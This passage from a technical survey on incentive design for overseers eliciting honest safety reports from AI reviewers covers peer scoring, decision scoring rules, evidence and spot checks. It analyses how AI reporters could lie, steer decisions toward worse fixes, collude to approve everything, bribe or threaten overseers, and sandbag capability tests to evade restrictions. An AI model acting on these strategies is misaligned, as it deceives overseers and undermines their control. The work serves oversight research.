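so the lie costs Λ|*p* − *q*|². Let *δ* be the smallest value of |*p* − *q*|² for any two types, and *M* the most by which two types' utilities from the instructed actions can differ. Lying gains at most *M* and costs at least Λ*δ*, so any Λ of at least *M*/*δ* is enough. For the two reviewers with 90% accuracy, |*p* − *q*|² is 2 × 0.64² = 0.82, which is the gap between 0.70 for the truth and −0.11 for a lie.

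The paper's example with two types fits a pair of reviewers who search different parts of the code. Half of all changes are safe, and then neither reviewer finds anything. If a change is unsafe, exactly one of them finds the flaw, and it is equally likely to be either. Each reviewer must then approve or reject the change and always prefers to approve. The company wants both to approve safe changes and both to reject unsafe ones. The scores, before multiplying by Λ, are:

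| Own report | Other reports "nothing found" | Other reports "flaw found" |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing found" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Flaw found" | 1 | −1 |

A reviewer that found nothing believes with probability 2/3 that the other also found nothing. Its expected score is 5/9 if it tells the truth and 1/3 if it lies. A reviewer that found the flaw is certain that the other found nothing, so its expected score is 1 if it tells the truth and 7/9 if it lies. In both cases, honesty raises the expected score by 2/9. Both types of reviewer have the same preferences, so neither gains anything else by posing as the other, and any positive Λ is enough to make honesty the better choice. Rewarding simple agreement would fail here, because a reviewer that found the flaw could agree with the other only by hiding the flaw.

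This game also has uninformative equilibria. If one reviewer always claims a flaw and the other always reports nothing, the company never installs anything. The reviewers earn 1 and 1/9 respectively, and each would earn less by changing its report.

### Different observations must lead to different beliefs

If one reviewer reads only the login code and the other only the payment code, and flaws in the two are unrelated, neither learns anything about the other's report from its own reading. The score a reviewer can expect from any given report then doesn't depend on what it read, so the score gives it no reason to report truthfully. Miller and colleagues show that reporters who observe the same thing with independent errors almost never have exactly this problem, but they can come close. With 60% accuracy instead of 90%, two readings match 52% of the time, and |*p* − *q*|² falls from 0.82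 to 0.0032. The overseer would have to scale the score up by 256 times as much to create the same penalty for lying.

Proposition 7 requires agents to have different beliefs even if they differ only in what they want. Two AI systems that saw the same flaw and expect the same reports from their peers will have the same expected score for any report, even if their aims differ. A large enough score can still get both to reveal the flaw, but not their aims.

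A related difficulty arises when reports are coarser than what reporters observe. A reviewer usually has some degree of suspicion but must report either "safe" or "unsafe". When there are only two states, Miller and colleagues can set cut-offs at which reporters classify their suspicions honestly, provided that stronger suspicion always means a flaw is more likely. They leave more complicated cases open. Frongillo notes that the determinant score generally does not give reporters an incentive to be truthful when they have to round off what they saw.

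### The overseer must know those beliefs

The prediction score works only if the overseer makes the same prediction as an honest reporter would. The simplest way to ensure this is a *common prior*, where all parties start from the same probabilities for states and observations. Bergemann and colleagues allow the agents to start from different probabilities, but the overseer must still know what each type believes about the others.

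Suppose the overseer assumes a change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, while the reviewers know that 95% of changes are safe. A reviewer that sees a flaw expects the other to say "safe" with probability 0.64. Its expected reward is then 0.11 for reporting the flaw and 0.48 for calling the change safe.

A reviewer that is better than its peers has the same problem. If it finds a subtle flaw that it expects the other reviewer to miss nine times in ten, it earns −0.22 on average by reporting the flaw and 0.81 by hiding it. The overseer would be penalising the most valuable report it could get. Miller and colleagues propose letting reporters state whatever else they know that bears on the others' reports. Here, the overseer could add "unsafe, but hard to spot" to the possible answers and attach a different prediction to it. They also advise asking reporters for their general expectations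 before they see the case, because seeing it may influence those expectations.

Scoring across many tasks doesn't require this knowledge, but it assumes that the tasks look alike until a reporter examines them. Suppose each of two teams writes half of the changes, and both reviewers call the first team's changes safe and the second team's unsafe. They always agree about the same change and agree half of the time about different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the 0.32 they would earn by reading the changes and reporting honestly. Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to Gao and colleagues, who suggested checking a random fraction of reports against the truth instead.

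### The rewards must outweigh the stakes

Most work on peer scoring assumes that reporters care about their reports only because of the reward. Shnayder and colleagues say that this assumption excludes a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. It also excludes the software reviewers, because they want the change installed.

Miller and colleagues propose multiplying the score until it outweighs the outside interest. Suppose the overseer installs a change only if both reviewers report "safe", and each has a stake *g* in installation. If one reviewer sees a flaw but reports "safe", and its peer is honest, the change is installed only if the peer misses the flaw, which has a probability of 0.18. With the quadratic score, the lie lowers the reviewer's expected score by 0.82Λ and raises its expected benefit from installation by 0.18*g*, so honesty is an equilibrium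 if Λ is at least 0.22*g*. As with a lone reporter, the overseer needs to know an upper bound on *g*.

Reporters' stakes in the decision undermine honesty more under the rules that use many tasks. If both reviewers always say "safe", each scores 0 but gets every change installed. Honest reviewers score 0.32Λ and get 41% of changes installed. Reviewers therefore do better by being honest only if Λ is at least 1.84*g*. Even then, "always safe" remains an equilibrium. When one reviewer always says "safe", the other scores 0 on average whatever it does, so only its stake affects its choice, and it says "safe" too. The determinant score has the same weakness, so neither rule makes honesty a best choice against every strategy once the reporters care about the decision.

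One remedy is to make reporters unsure whether their peer is honest. Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, study networks in which observers report on a source that can distort what they see. Honesty becomes the only equilibrium of their mechanism if there is some chance that one observer is always honest, for example because the network's owner runs that observer. They don't apply this to reviewers with a stake, who would need large rewards if that chance were small. If a reviewer thinks its peer has a 5% chance of being honest and otherwise always says "safe", the rule that subtracts agreement across tasks makes reporting flaws worthwhile only when Λ is about 30*g* or more. Milionis and colleagues also prove that generally no mechanism resists collusion in their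 setting.

Large rewards create problems of their own when the reporters are people or firms. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a proof by Robert that Cremer and McLean's result fails if bidders can't pay large losses or dislike risk. An overseer that uses training scores as rewards can't bankrupt a reporter, but a limit on the size of the scores has the same effect as a limit on what bidders can pay. If Λ can't exceed 10, the quadratic score in the software example keeps an honest equilibrium only for stakes up to about 45.

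## Scoring predictions that decide the action

Peer scoring suits an overseer that never learns the state. An overseer that acts usually learns something from the outcome, and it can use a proper scoring rule to reward reporters for predicting that outcome. This is difficult because a prediction can change which action the overseer takes, and therefore the outcome.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single prediction can be right, because a prediction above 70% brings the care that cuts the risk to 20%, and any other prediction leaves the risk at 90%. The prediction with the best expected score is exactly 70%, which denies the patient extra care.

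The hospital can instead ask for the risk under each option. The correct answers, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, then don't depend on what the hospital decides. But the hospital will see the outcome of only one option, so it can't penalize a false answer about the other. If the reporter falsely puts the risk with extra care at 95%, the hospital withholds the care and scores only the accurate answer of 90%. That answer earns a better score on average than an accurate 20% would, because the outcome is less uncertain.

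### How a lone reporter gains by steering

Suppose the company's software has a fault and there is time to install only one of two fixes. Fix A works with probability 0.5 and fix B with probability 0.25. The overseer installs whichever fix the reporter rates higher. The reporter's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that then occurs.

An honest reporter leads the overseer to install fix A and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. If it instead claims that fix A works with probability only 0.2, the overseer installs fix B. The reporter's honest prediction for fix B then scores 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56 on average. The reporter scores higher by steering the overseer to the worse fix, because that fix's failure is easier to predict.

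Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published this example in 2010, along with a proof that the problem is general. They considered symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike and so don't require the overseer to say which it prefers. If the overseer always takes the action with the best prediction, no symmetric rule can ensure that a lone reporter reveals the best action and predicts its outcome honestly. When there are two outcomes, any symmetric, strictly proper rule gives an honest reporter the lowest expected score at even odds, and a higher one as the odds move towards certainty in either direction. If the best action has even odds, the reporter therefore gains by steering the overseer to almost any other action.

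### Remedies with one reporter

The overseer can give every action some chance of being chosen. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) divides the score by the probability the overseer gave to the action it took. Suppose the overseer installs the higher-rated fix with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. If it installs the unlikely fix, it multiplies the score by 100, which exactly offsets the 1% chance of installing it. The reporter's expected total is therefore the sum of its expected scores for both fixes, whichever fix its report makes more likely. Honest reports give an expected total of −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.25, while rating fix A at 0.2 gives −1.48.

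Chen and colleagues prove that honesty about every action can be strictly best only if every action has some chance of being taken. If the overseer will never take an action, no outcome can show whether a prediction about it was true. The overseer must therefore be willing to take actions it expects to go badly. Chen and colleagues call this commitment "simply not credible" for a manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, and the problem is worse for a software change that everyone predicts will be disastrous. Making bad actions rarer increases the multiplier, so the amount the overseer might have to pay has no upper limit. In training, as Hudson points out, very rare actions also require very large amounts of data.

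The other remedy is to give the reporter a share in the overseer's success. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the reporter recommends an action and states its expected utility to the overseer. If a working fix is worth 1 and a failed one 0, one of their rules amounts to giving the reporter *m* shares when it states the value *m*, charging it *m*²/2, and paying it 1 per share if the fix works. If the fix works with probability *p*, the reporter's expected payoff is *mp* − *m*²/2, which reaches its maximum of *p*²/2 at *m* = *p*. That maximum is 0.125 for recommending fix A and only 0.031 for fix B. Because each additional share costs more than the last, the reporter stops buying when the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, which reveals its estimate.

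Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when predictions decide the action, scoring rules can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected utility, but not about anything else concerning its possible outcomes. An honest reporter must receive the same expected score for recommending a certain gain of 50 as for recommending an even chance of 0 or 100. Any bonus for describing the odds correctly would sometimes lead the reporter to recommend a worse but more predictable action.

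An overseer can safely add a small bonus for accurate predictions if it knows that the actions are far enough apart in value. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) assumes that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than a known amount Δ. The overseer pays the reporter the utility it obtains plus Δ times a proper score between 0 and 1. The two fixes differ by 0.25 in expected utility, so with Δ = 0.2 the bonus is at most 0.2, which is too small to make up for recommending fix B.

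Both versions require the overseer to measure its own utility. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's longer account of the work, objects that an overseer that could specify its utility in advance would already have solved much of the AI alignment problem. If the overseer instead reports afterwards how satisfied it is, a capable system could gain by bribing or threatening the overseer.

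Boeken and colleagues also have a method that doesn't use the overseer's utility, but it requires several observed outcomes of the same action. Suppose the company installs the chosen fix at *n* separate sites, the reporter predicted a success rate of *f*, and the observed rate is *r*. The reporter's penalty is

(*r* − *f*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

The second term removes the part of the error that comes from chance, so the average penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the true probability. An honest prediction has an average penalty of zero for either fix. The reporter no longer gains by steering the overseer toward fix B, but it also loses nothing by doing so.

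### Scoring reporters against each other

With two reporters, the overseer can avoid these costs, at least in theory. In the first version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), each reporter's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others:

*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ, *o*) − average of *s*(*p*ⱼ, *o*) over all other reporters *j*.

Here *o* is the outcome of the action the overseer took, *p*ᵢ is reporter *i*'s prediction for that action, and *s* is a symmetric, strictly proper score. The rewards always add up to zero. If the overseer takes a more predictable action, every honest reporter's score rises by the same amount, so nobody's reward changes.

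The overseer also needs a rule for conflicting predictions. Under Hudson's "optimistic" rule, it judges each action by the most favourable prediction about it, then takes the action that looks best. The table applies this rule to the two fixes, using the logarithmic score. Predictions not shown in the table are honest.

| First reporter | Second reporter | Fix installed | First reporter's score | Second reporter's score | First reporter's reward |
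|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Rates A at 0.2 | Honest | A | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| Rates B at 0.6 | Honest | B | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |
| Rates A at 0.2 | Rates A at 0.2 | B | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |
| Honest | Rates A at 0.2 | A | −0.693 | −0.916 | 0.223 |

Neither reporter gains by lying if the other is honest. If both understate fix A, the overseer installs fix B, but this is not an equilibrium because either reporter could then earn 0.223 by telling the truth. If the overseer instead judged each fix by the less favourable prediction, telling the truth about fix A would not get it installed unless the reporter also understated fix B.

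The general proof starts from the fact that every reporter's expected reward is zero in any equilibrium. With two reporters, this holds because their rewards add up to zero and either can secure zero by copying the other's predictions. Now suppose a reporter predicts a better outcome for some action than the best action would really produce. Any such prediction is false, and the overseer will act on one. The other reporter can then earn a positive reward by telling the truth about the chosen action, which doesn't change the choice. Since no equilibrium allows a positive reward, no reporter can be making such a prediction in equilibrium.

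Suppose instead that one reporter understates how good the outcome of the best action would be. The other can predict that outcome truthfully, which leads the overseer to take the action and again earns the truthful reporter a positive reward. So in every equilibrium, the overseer takes the best action and both reporters predict its outcome honestly.

Optimism may be hard to stick to, since the overseer has to disregard the more pessimistic of two conflicting predictions. Hudson shows that averaging the predictions also works with two reporters if the overseer maximizes expected utility. So does picking a reporter at random and following its predictions.

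Reporters neither gain nor lose by being honest about actions the overseer doesn't take, but they can underrate those actions only so far. If one reporter rates fix B at 0.01, the other can rate it at 0.51, get it installed, and earn about 0.46 because its prediction is less wrong. With these numbers, neither reporter can rate fix B below about 0.08 in equilibrium. If the overseer wants honest predictions about several actions, it can randomise among those it finds acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the overseer to risk an action that the reporters predict will be disastrous.

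The overseer must also describe the actions in enough detail. If it asks only which restaurant to go to, a reporter's prediction may still influence what the overseer orders there. Detailed descriptions can produce very many actions, but Hudson shows that the overseer can search them by repeatedly asking which half to keep. A thousand actions take about ten rounds.

### Why other symmetric scores fail

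Hudson also argues that zero-sum scores are the only symmetric ones that work. The 2025 version states this more carefully. It requires honesty about the chosen action to be strictly best whichever action the overseer takes, and it allows each reporter's score to include an extra term that depends only on the other reporters' predictions. These terms can stop the scores from adding up to zero, but they don't affect incentives because no reporter can influence its own term.

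Hudson concludes that training is unlikely to produce the right incentive by accident. Developers who train a model for accuracy on outcomes its predictions influence would have to introduce the competition deliberately. The result doesn't rule out Oesterheld and Conitzer's shares, which are not symmetric because they pay more for outcomes the overseer prefers.

### Training experiments

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network with random weights determined the true probabilities. The simulated overseer had random preferences and usually chose the action that looked best. Training took into account every way a prediction could affect the predicting network's score, including by changing the overseer's choice, so the network learned to steer that choice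 whenever doing so raised its score.

One group of networks trained only on their own accuracy. In a second group, each network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. In the third group, the two competing predictions came from the same network, but randomly switching off some of its units made them differ slightly.

The networks without competition became the most accurate about the actions the overseer chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from that point the overseer's utility stopped improving. With either form of competition, accuracy across all actions kept rising, and so did the overseer's utility. Hudson reports that both differences from the group without competition were statistically significant.

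A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as training in which predictions couldn't affect the overseer's choice, since the two methods make almost the same adjustments. Competition between slightly different predictions reduced steering further and faster. This advantage was statistically significant compared with training without influence, but not compared with the identical copy. Neither switching to the squared-error score nor averaging the predictions made a major difference.

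These experiments confirm that subtracting a rival's score removes the pressure to steer the decision when that pressure comes directly from training. They are weaker evidence about a system that works out for itself how its predictions will affect a decision. Hudson makes a similar point in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, whose theory is meant for systems that pursue goals more deliberately than current models do.

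### When the reporters know different things

The proof assumes every reporter knows the true probabilities. Suppose the second reporter knows nothing and gives every fix a probability of 0.5, and the overseer averages the predictions. If the first reporter is honest, the averages are 0.5 for fix A and 0.375 for fix B, so the overseer installs fix A and both rewards are zero. If the first reporter instead rates fix A at 0.2, fix A's average falls to 0.35 and the overseer installs fix B. The first reporter's expected reward is then −0.562 + 0.693 = 0.131. The second reporter's score is the same whatever happens, so subtracting it doesn't remove the first reporter's gain from steering the choice. More generally, each reporter does best when the overseer chooses the action on which its expected score most exceeds its rival's.

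Private information causes a second problem. The overseer's choice of an action reveals something about what the other reporters predicted. A reporter scored only if the overseer takes the action should therefore predict what would happen given that choice, which may differ from what it believes when it reports. Hudson looked for a joint score that handles private information and came to doubt that one exists. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* conjectures that repeated public predictions could bring the reporters to the same beliefs, but the reporters might lie in early rounds to mislead their rivals. The 2025 paper still lists the problem as open.

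An overseer may want to know which reporter is better informed and then rely on that one. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies two rivals that choose actions instead of stating probabilities. One makes the decisions, the other recommends alternatives, and an observer sees only the outcomes of the decisions. One rival knows everything the other knows and more, and each wants only to be judged the better informed. The observer can identify the better-informed rival in the long run from an average score if the two choose at the same time, but no such score works in general if one responds to the other's choice. With two actions, no score can both identify the better-informed rival and guarantee more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would bring, and choosing at random also achieves half.

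Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, but each copy must treat the other's prediction as fixed. If a copy concludes that the other will match whatever it predicts, it expects a reward of zero for any prediction and has no reason to be honest. Hudson notes that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model treats the other copy's prediction as fixed. The joint score also doesn't penalise a mistake that both copies make.

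Oesterheld and Conitzer's method has an advantage when reporters have different information. They show that if the reporters have a common prior and each holds shares in the overseer's success, honesty is an equilibrium whatever private evidence each has. No reporter may hold a position that gains value when the overseer does badly. The drawback is that a reporter is rewarded even if its evidence is useless.

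In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one of two reporters sometimes knows which action is best, and the other knows the probabilities of each action's outcomes. When the first recommends an action, the overseer always takes it and rewards that reporter in proportion to the resulting utility. The overseer can then use an ordinary proper score for the second reporter's prediction, because that prediction can't change the action.

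### Gains that the score does not cancel

The joint score removes only the points a reporter could gain by steering the decision. Suppose a reporter wants fix B installed for reasons unrelated to its score. Under the optimistic rule, it can get fix B chosen over an honest rival's objection by rating fix B just above 0.5, which lowers its score by about 0.13 points. If having fix B installed is worth more to it than that, it will lie unless the overseer scales up the scores. If both reporters want fix B and each values it at more than 0.22 points, both can rate fix A at 0.2 in equilibrium, and neither loses any points.

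Reporters that care only about points are less of a problem, even when they cooperate, because whatever one gains the others lose. Hudson finds that cooperation can help when the overseer averages three or more predictions. A single honest reporter may then be unable to correct the average, but the others together can expose a reporter that understates how good the best action is.

The theory also assumes that reporters can influence the outcome only through their predictions. A commenter on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* describes a forecaster that bribes the favourite to drop out of a presidential race and then bets on the other candidate. Hudson accepts that such a reporter could make its own predictions come true. The joint score would reward it for doing so, because its rivals' predictions would be wrong.

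## Evidence and spot checks when reports are partly verifiable

So far, the overseer has judged reports by comparing them with each other or with what happened after it acted. It can often also check part of a report directly. A reporter may hold *evidence*, which it can show or withhold but cannot fabricate. If the reporter has no evidence, the overseer can still make *spot checks*, which are random inspections that take resources but reveal whether a report was true. In other cases, a reporter may be able to lie, but larger lies take more work or bring a larger penalty.

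### Evidence that a reporter can withhold

Suppose a failing test proves that a software change is unsafe, because anyone can rerun the test and see the software break. Nothing proves that a change is safe, since a change that passes a thousand tests may fail the next one. Suppose also that half of all changes are unsafe, and that a reviewer reading an unsafe change finds a failing test 80% of the time.

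A wary reviewer, whose goal is to have every change rejected, shows every failing test it finds. It may call all the other changes unsafe too, but the overseer can ignore any claim without a test. If the wary reviewer shows no failing test, the probability that the change is unsafe falls from 1/2 to 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. An eager reviewer, whose goal is to have every change installed, withholds any failing tests it finds, so the probability stays at 1/2. Adding a second eager reviewer doesn't help, because it withholds them too.

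When reviewers could only make claims, an overseer could learn nothing from an eager and a wary reviewer together about whether to install a change. When they can also show evidence, the wary reviewer is useful on its own. The value of evidence depends on whether the reporter that holds it has an incentive to show it to the overseer.

The overseer can sometimes arrange this by asking for a different kind of evidence. If a reviewer can prove that a change has some safety property whenever it does, an eager reviewer will supply the proof, and the overseer can treat a missing proof as a sign that the change lacks the property. This inference is weaker if honest reviewers sometimes can't find a proof that exists.

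If both reviewers are eager, the overseer can reward them for showing failing tests. A reviewer that shows one loses at most *g*, its stake in installation, so if the reward is above *g*, showing the test is its best choice whatever the other reviewer does. This removes the equilibrium in which both always say "safe". A reviewer can earn the reward only if there is a real flaw, so the reward doesn't encourage false alarms the way a reward for merely saying "unsafe" would. This assumes that reviewers can't plant flaws themselves.

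### Partial proofs from several reporters

The overseer can learn the state even if nobody can prove it. Suppose a change should go to 0%, 50% or 100% of computers, and both reviewers know which. Neither can prove the right figure, but either can disprove a figure that is too high by showing that the change fails on a computer that shouldn't get it.

The overseer asks the eager reviewer for the right share and then lets the wary reviewer object. If the wary reviewer disproves the figure, the overseer doesn't install the change anywhere. Otherwise, it acts on the figure. The wary reviewer wants the share to be as small as possible, so it will disprove any exaggeration. The eager reviewer therefore can't gain by exaggerating, and the overseer learns the right share without anyone having to show evidence. With two eager reviewers, nobody would object to an exaggeration. In 1995, Barton Lipman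 and Duane Seppi analysed partial proofs from informed parties that speak in turn.

### When the best rule relies on a lie

The revelation principle lets the overseer consider only rules under which reporters tell the truth, but its proof assumes that a reporter can make any report. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, study a reporter whose possible claims depend on what it knows, and find that the principle then holds only under certain conditions.

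Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, retells their counterexample, which fits a software change with three possible grades: clean, minor flaw and dangerous. A quick test exposes a claim that is two grades too favourable but not one that is off by one grade. A reviewer that wants everything installed can therefore call a dangerous change "minor" but not "clean", and can call a minor flaw "clean". The overseer wants to install all but the dangerous changes.

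The overseer can accept changes with minor flaws and keep out dangerous ones by installing only changes that the reviewer calls "clean". This rule depends on the reviewer lying about minor flaws. The reviewer will call changes with minor flaws "clean", but it can't do the same for dangerous changes. If the rule asked for the truth instead, the overseer would have to install changes reported as "minor", and the reviewer would then report dangerous changes as "minor".

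The revelation principle still holds if the possible lies are nested, meaning that if one type of reporter can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. The example violates this condition because a dangerous change can pass for a minor flaw and a minor flaw can pass for a clean change, but a dangerous change can't pass for a clean one.

Strausz restores the principle by separating the claim from the evidence. The reviewer first says what it found, and the mechanism then determines the decision and the evidence it must present. If the reviewer claims "minor flaw", the overseer installs the change only if it passes the test for a clean change. A change with a minor flaw passes this test but one with a dangerous flaw fails, so the reviewer has no reason to lie. Strausz also shows that simpler rules that attach only a decision to each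 message can achieve as much if some outcome is bad for the reporter whatever it knows. The month-long shutdown could be that outcome.

### Systems that can hide an ability

Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle for a nested case, in which systems can hide an ability but not fake one. This limit on false reports applies only to abilities, since a system can claim any preferences.

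Whether testing helps depends on how bias varies with ability. Suppose an AI system installs a change itself, and the company limits the share of computers it may use. The right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and losses grow with the square of the error. The system is equally likely to be one of two types:

| | Largest share it can handle | Share it wants, compared with the right one | Best limit if the company knew the type |
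|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 80% | 10 points higher | 80% |
| Stronger system | 100% | 40 points higher | 60% |

A limit *a* restrains a system with bias *b* whenever the right share is above *a* − *b*. The best limit equals the average right share in those cases, (*a* − *b* + 1)/2, which gives *a* = 1 − *b*. For the weaker system, the best limit is 90%, which is more than it can handle anyway.

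If the company bases these limits on test scores, the stronger system will underperform to get the looser limit. AI researchers call this *sandbagging*, and Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which language models sandbagged after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. To prevent it, the company must never set a lower limit for a higher score. The best it can do here is to give both systems the same limit of about 71%, so the test doesn't help it set the limits.

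If the biases are reversed, the best limits are 60% for the weaker system and 90% for the stronger one. The stronger system then has no reason to underperform, and the weaker one can't raise its score. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing is useless whenever bias rises with ability, and that whenever bias falls with ability, the designer does as well as if it knew the type. They assume the designer knows how bias and ability are related, which nobody yet knows for AI systems.

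### When a second reporter reduces disclosure

Adding reporters can lead each one to show less evidence. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study reporters that each want to move the overseer's belief in one direction but may hold evidence pointing either way. Their observations are independent, given the state. If showing evidence costs nothing, adding a second reporter doesn't change what the first one shows. If showing it is costly, each shows less when the other shows more. If hiding it is costly, each shows more when the other does.

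One of their examples can describe an eager reviewer and a wary one. Half of all changes are safe, and each reviewer holds evidence 80% of the time. The evidence is conclusive in 30% of those cases and otherwise points the right way 70% of the time. Showing evidence lowers a reviewer's payoff by 0.36. On the same scale, the eager reviewer gains 1 when the overseer goes from certain that a change is unsafe to certain that it is safe.

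Suppose the eager reviewer is alone and has inconclusive evidence that a change is safe. Showing it raises the overseer's belief that the change is safe to 0.7, which is worth 0.34 to the reviewer after subtracting the cost of showing it. Staying silent leaves the belief at 0.307, so the reviewer shows the evidence. Now suppose the overseer adds a wary reviewer that shows only conclusive evidence. The eager reviewer expects the wary reviewer's report or silence to move the overseer's belief towards the truth. Since it thinks the change is probably safe, it expects the belief to be 0.341 if it stays silent itself. This is slightly better than the 0.34 from showing its evidence, so it stays silent.

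In the only equilibrium with both reviewers, each shows only conclusive evidence. The overseer's average squared error is 0.190 with both reviewers, 0.186 with either one alone, and 0.25 with none.

When hiding evidence can bring a penalty, for example because an audit may find it later, a reviewer hides evidence only if its silence makes the overseer's belief too favourable. A second reviewer is likely to correct that belief, so the first has less reason to hide evidence. Kartik and colleagues prove that the overseer always gains from an additional reviewer in this case. An overseer should therefore make evidence easy to submit and penalise hidden test results before adding reviewers.

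The results change if the reviewers hold the same evidence, as two copies of one model might. Suppose showing it is free and each copy finds it with probability 0.8. If both copies have the same bias, each shows more than it would alone, because the overseer is more suspicious when both are silent. At least one of them finds the evidence 96% of the time. If their biases are opposed, each shows less, because the overseer may take one copy's silence as a sign that the other is hiding something.

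### How often to check

A spot check can deter a lie even when a reporter has no evidence to show. Suppose a reviewer has found a flaw and would gain *g* from getting the change installed. The overseer inspects a fraction *q* of "safe" reports, an inspection exposes a false one with probability *d*, and the penalty is *F*. Lying gains the reviewer at most *g* and costs it *qdF* on average, so it does best to be honest if

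*qdF* ≥ *g*.

With a stake of 10 points and inspections that catch 80% of false reports, the smallest sufficient penalties are:

| Share of "safe" reports inspected | Smallest penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 62.5 |
| 5% | 250 |
| 1% | 1,250 |

If a specialist charges $5,000 per inspection, inspecting 5% of these reports costs an average of $250 per report. If the overseer inspects before deciding, a reviewer it catches also loses the installation, so the penalty can be smaller by *g*.

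The condition doesn't depend on what other reporters do, so a spot check works even with one reporter. With several, it also removes the equilibrium in which they all always say "safe". As with scores, the overseer needs an upper limit on the stake. It must also keep inspecting even if it never finds a lie.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, note that a few checks are enough when penalties are harsh, but that in most real applications a person's payoff can't go below zero. An overseer that trains AI systems isn't bound by this limit and can give very low scores, although a system may learn little from a penalty it rarely receives. If penalties are capped at 100 points, the overseer in the example must inspect at least 12.5% of "safe" reports. With a cap of 12 points, even inspecting every report isn't enough.

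When reviewers are unsure, a very large penalty also punishes honest mistakes. A reviewer that thinks a change is unsafe with probability *m* expects to lose *mqdF* by calling it safe, so it reports "unsafe" whenever *m* is above *g*/(*qdF*). If 5% of changes are inspected, a reviewer facing a penalty of 250 calls a change safe unless it is certain of a flaw, while one facing a penalty of 25,000 reports "unsafe" whenever it sees more than a 1% chance of a flaw.

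If rejecting a safe change costs the company 10 and installing an unsafe one costs 100, the company wants to reject a change when the chance of a flaw is above 1/11. A penalty of 2,750 gives the reviewer the same threshold. The overseer must know the actual stake to set this penalty, because using an upper limit on the stake would make the reviewer too cautious.

The probability *d* must also apply to the lies a reviewer would choose to tell. If inspectors catch 95% of ordinary flaws but only 10% of subtle ones, a reviewer can limit its lies to the subtle ones. At a 5% inspection rate, the penalty must then be 2,000 rather than about 211.

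### Whether peer scoring saves checks

An overseer could try to reduce inspections by using peer scoring for the reports it doesn't check. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, find that this can require more inspections instead. In their model, reporters care about their reward and the effort of looking closely. They can also see, without effort, a feature that is unrelated to the truth and looks the same to everyone, such as the length of an essay.

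The earlier example, in which reviewers judge a change by which of two teams wrote it instead of reading it, shows the effect. Suppose the team is unrelated to safety, and reading a change takes effort equivalent to losing 0.02 points and gives a reviewer the right answer 90% of the time. The overseer again subtracts agreement across different changes, but it compares checked reports with the truth and unchecked reports with the other reviewer's reports.

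| What both reviewers do | Score for a checked report | Peer score for an unchecked report |
|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Go by the team | 0 | 0.50 |

If the overseer pays a fixed amount for every unchecked report, honest reading is worthwhile when 0.4*p* ≥ 0.02, where *p* is the share of reports it checks. It therefore needs to check only 5%, whatever the other reviewer does. If it uses peer scores for the rest, both reviewers prefer going by the team unless

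0.4*p* + 0.32(1 − *p*) − 0.02 ≥ 0.5(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be at least 34.5%. To stop going by the team from being an equilibrium at all, the overseer would have to check about 58%. The peer score rewards the reviewers for using the shortcut, so the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of reading.

Gao and colleagues prove that fixed payments never need more checks than peer scoring does to make honesty the reporters' preferred equilibrium, under conditions met by every method they knew of. They consider only methods that don't require the overseer to know the probabilities of different observations.

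Xu and colleagues object to three assumptions behind this result. The first is that the reward for a checked report is fixed, although doubling it would halve the number of checks that the simpler rule needs. The second is that rewards add up across tasks, although a contest that rewards reporters by rank often motivates effort with a smaller total reward. The third is that every reporter who makes no effort sees exactly the same thing.

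In Xu and colleagues' simulations, 50 agents each labelled 50 tasks and were paid by rank. At moderate effort, several peer scores motivated the agents about as well as checking half the tasks, and simple agreement did better than checking 60%. However, the simulated agents always reported what they saw and had no shared shortcut.

Xu and colleagues accept that such shortcuts are common. For example, people who label a language model's answers can more easily judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. Two copies of one model are especially likely to notice the same superficial features, so Gao and colleagues' result seems the better guide for them.

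Neither paper covers reporters that have a stake in the decision. If one reviewer always says "safe", the other's peer score under the rule in the table averages zero whatever it reports. Checks alone must then outweigh that reviewer's stake, so peer scoring doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to rule out the equilibrium in which both always say "safe".

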